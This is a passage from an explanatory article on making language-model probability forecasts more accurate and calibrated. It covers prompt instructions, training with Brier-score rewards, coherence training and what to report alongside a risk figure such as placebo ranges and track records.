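In the main analysis, only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant. A simpler analysis also found significant benefits from the two instructions about base rates and similar cases. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combining the more promising instructions did not reliably help. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, worsened the score by 0.023.

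The instruction against anchoring barely changed accuracy, but the experiment was not designed to test whether it reduces drift. The questions contained no planted irrelevant numbers, so there was little for it to correct. The instruction moved the forecasts closer to 50%, from an average of 13.4 percentage points away to 11.9. A user can check whether such an instruction works by running the placebo test with and without it.

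One likely reason the Bayesian reasoning prompt did poorly while LEAP succeeded is that the prompt left the model to invent a prior, judge the evidence and do the arithmetic in one answer. LEAP separates these tasks and leaves the arithmetic to a program. The prompt also made forecasts more extreme, putting them an average of 19.9 points from 50%.

Other changes to the request can help with specific problems. Asking about related events together makes the answers more coherent, and asking first whether the answer can be known reduces unfounded forecasts. But giving a model its own answers and asking for weighted estimates each made some results worse, so a user should test these changes too.

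### Training for calibration or coherence

Developers can also change the model itself. Training often rewards a model only for giving the right answer, which can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. A correct guess earns the same reward at any stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score. If an answer has a probability s of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected reward is

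s - [s(1 - c)^2 + (1 - s)c^2].

This is highest when c = s, where it equals s^2. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, this kind of combined reward gave better accuracy than the Brier score alone on questions where the model had to supply the answer. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used only the Brier score.

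*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several strictly proper scores as training rewards. All the trained versions had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model on questions left out of training. They also gave low probabilities much more often, so part of the improvement may have come from removing a stable upward bias, which recalibration could have done with less computation. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for a direct comparison of such training and recalibration with the same data, model and computing budget.

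There is less evidence on training for coherence. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers that best followed Bayes' rule. This reduced the shift caused by the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.78 in log-odds. But the trained model also moved by 0.66 towards a stranger's opinion, which had hardly affected it before. When the researchers averaged five answers, the total shift was larger than before training. A second method, which rewarded the more consistent of two answers, reduced the total shift in both tests.

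Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed betting profit as a training signal, but they have not tried it. A model trained on that signal alone could succeed by giving the same coherent answers to every question. Training on outcomes might not reduce drift unless the training prompts included irrelevant text.

### What to report with a risk figure

Readers can't judge a figure such as "8%" without knowing how it was obtained. A report that includes one should give the full prompt, including any template text and saved notes, as well as the model version, the date, the elicitation format and the number of answers the figure is based on. If the figure was corrected, the report should describe the correction and show the original number beside the corrected one.

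A risk report should give the model's figure together with the range of its answers under placebo inputs. For supplier B in the invented example, the company would report 8%, with a range of 5% to 12%. That range crosses the 10% threshold, so irrelevant text could determine whether the company pays for a backup. The range is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out any error common to all the answers.

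The model's record on resolved cases supplies some of that missing information. If the model had made 60 earlier forecasts between 5% and 15%, and six of those deliveries had failed, the observed failure rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 20%. The cases should come from the same model, prompt and type of question, and the report should include the number of cases, even if it is zero.
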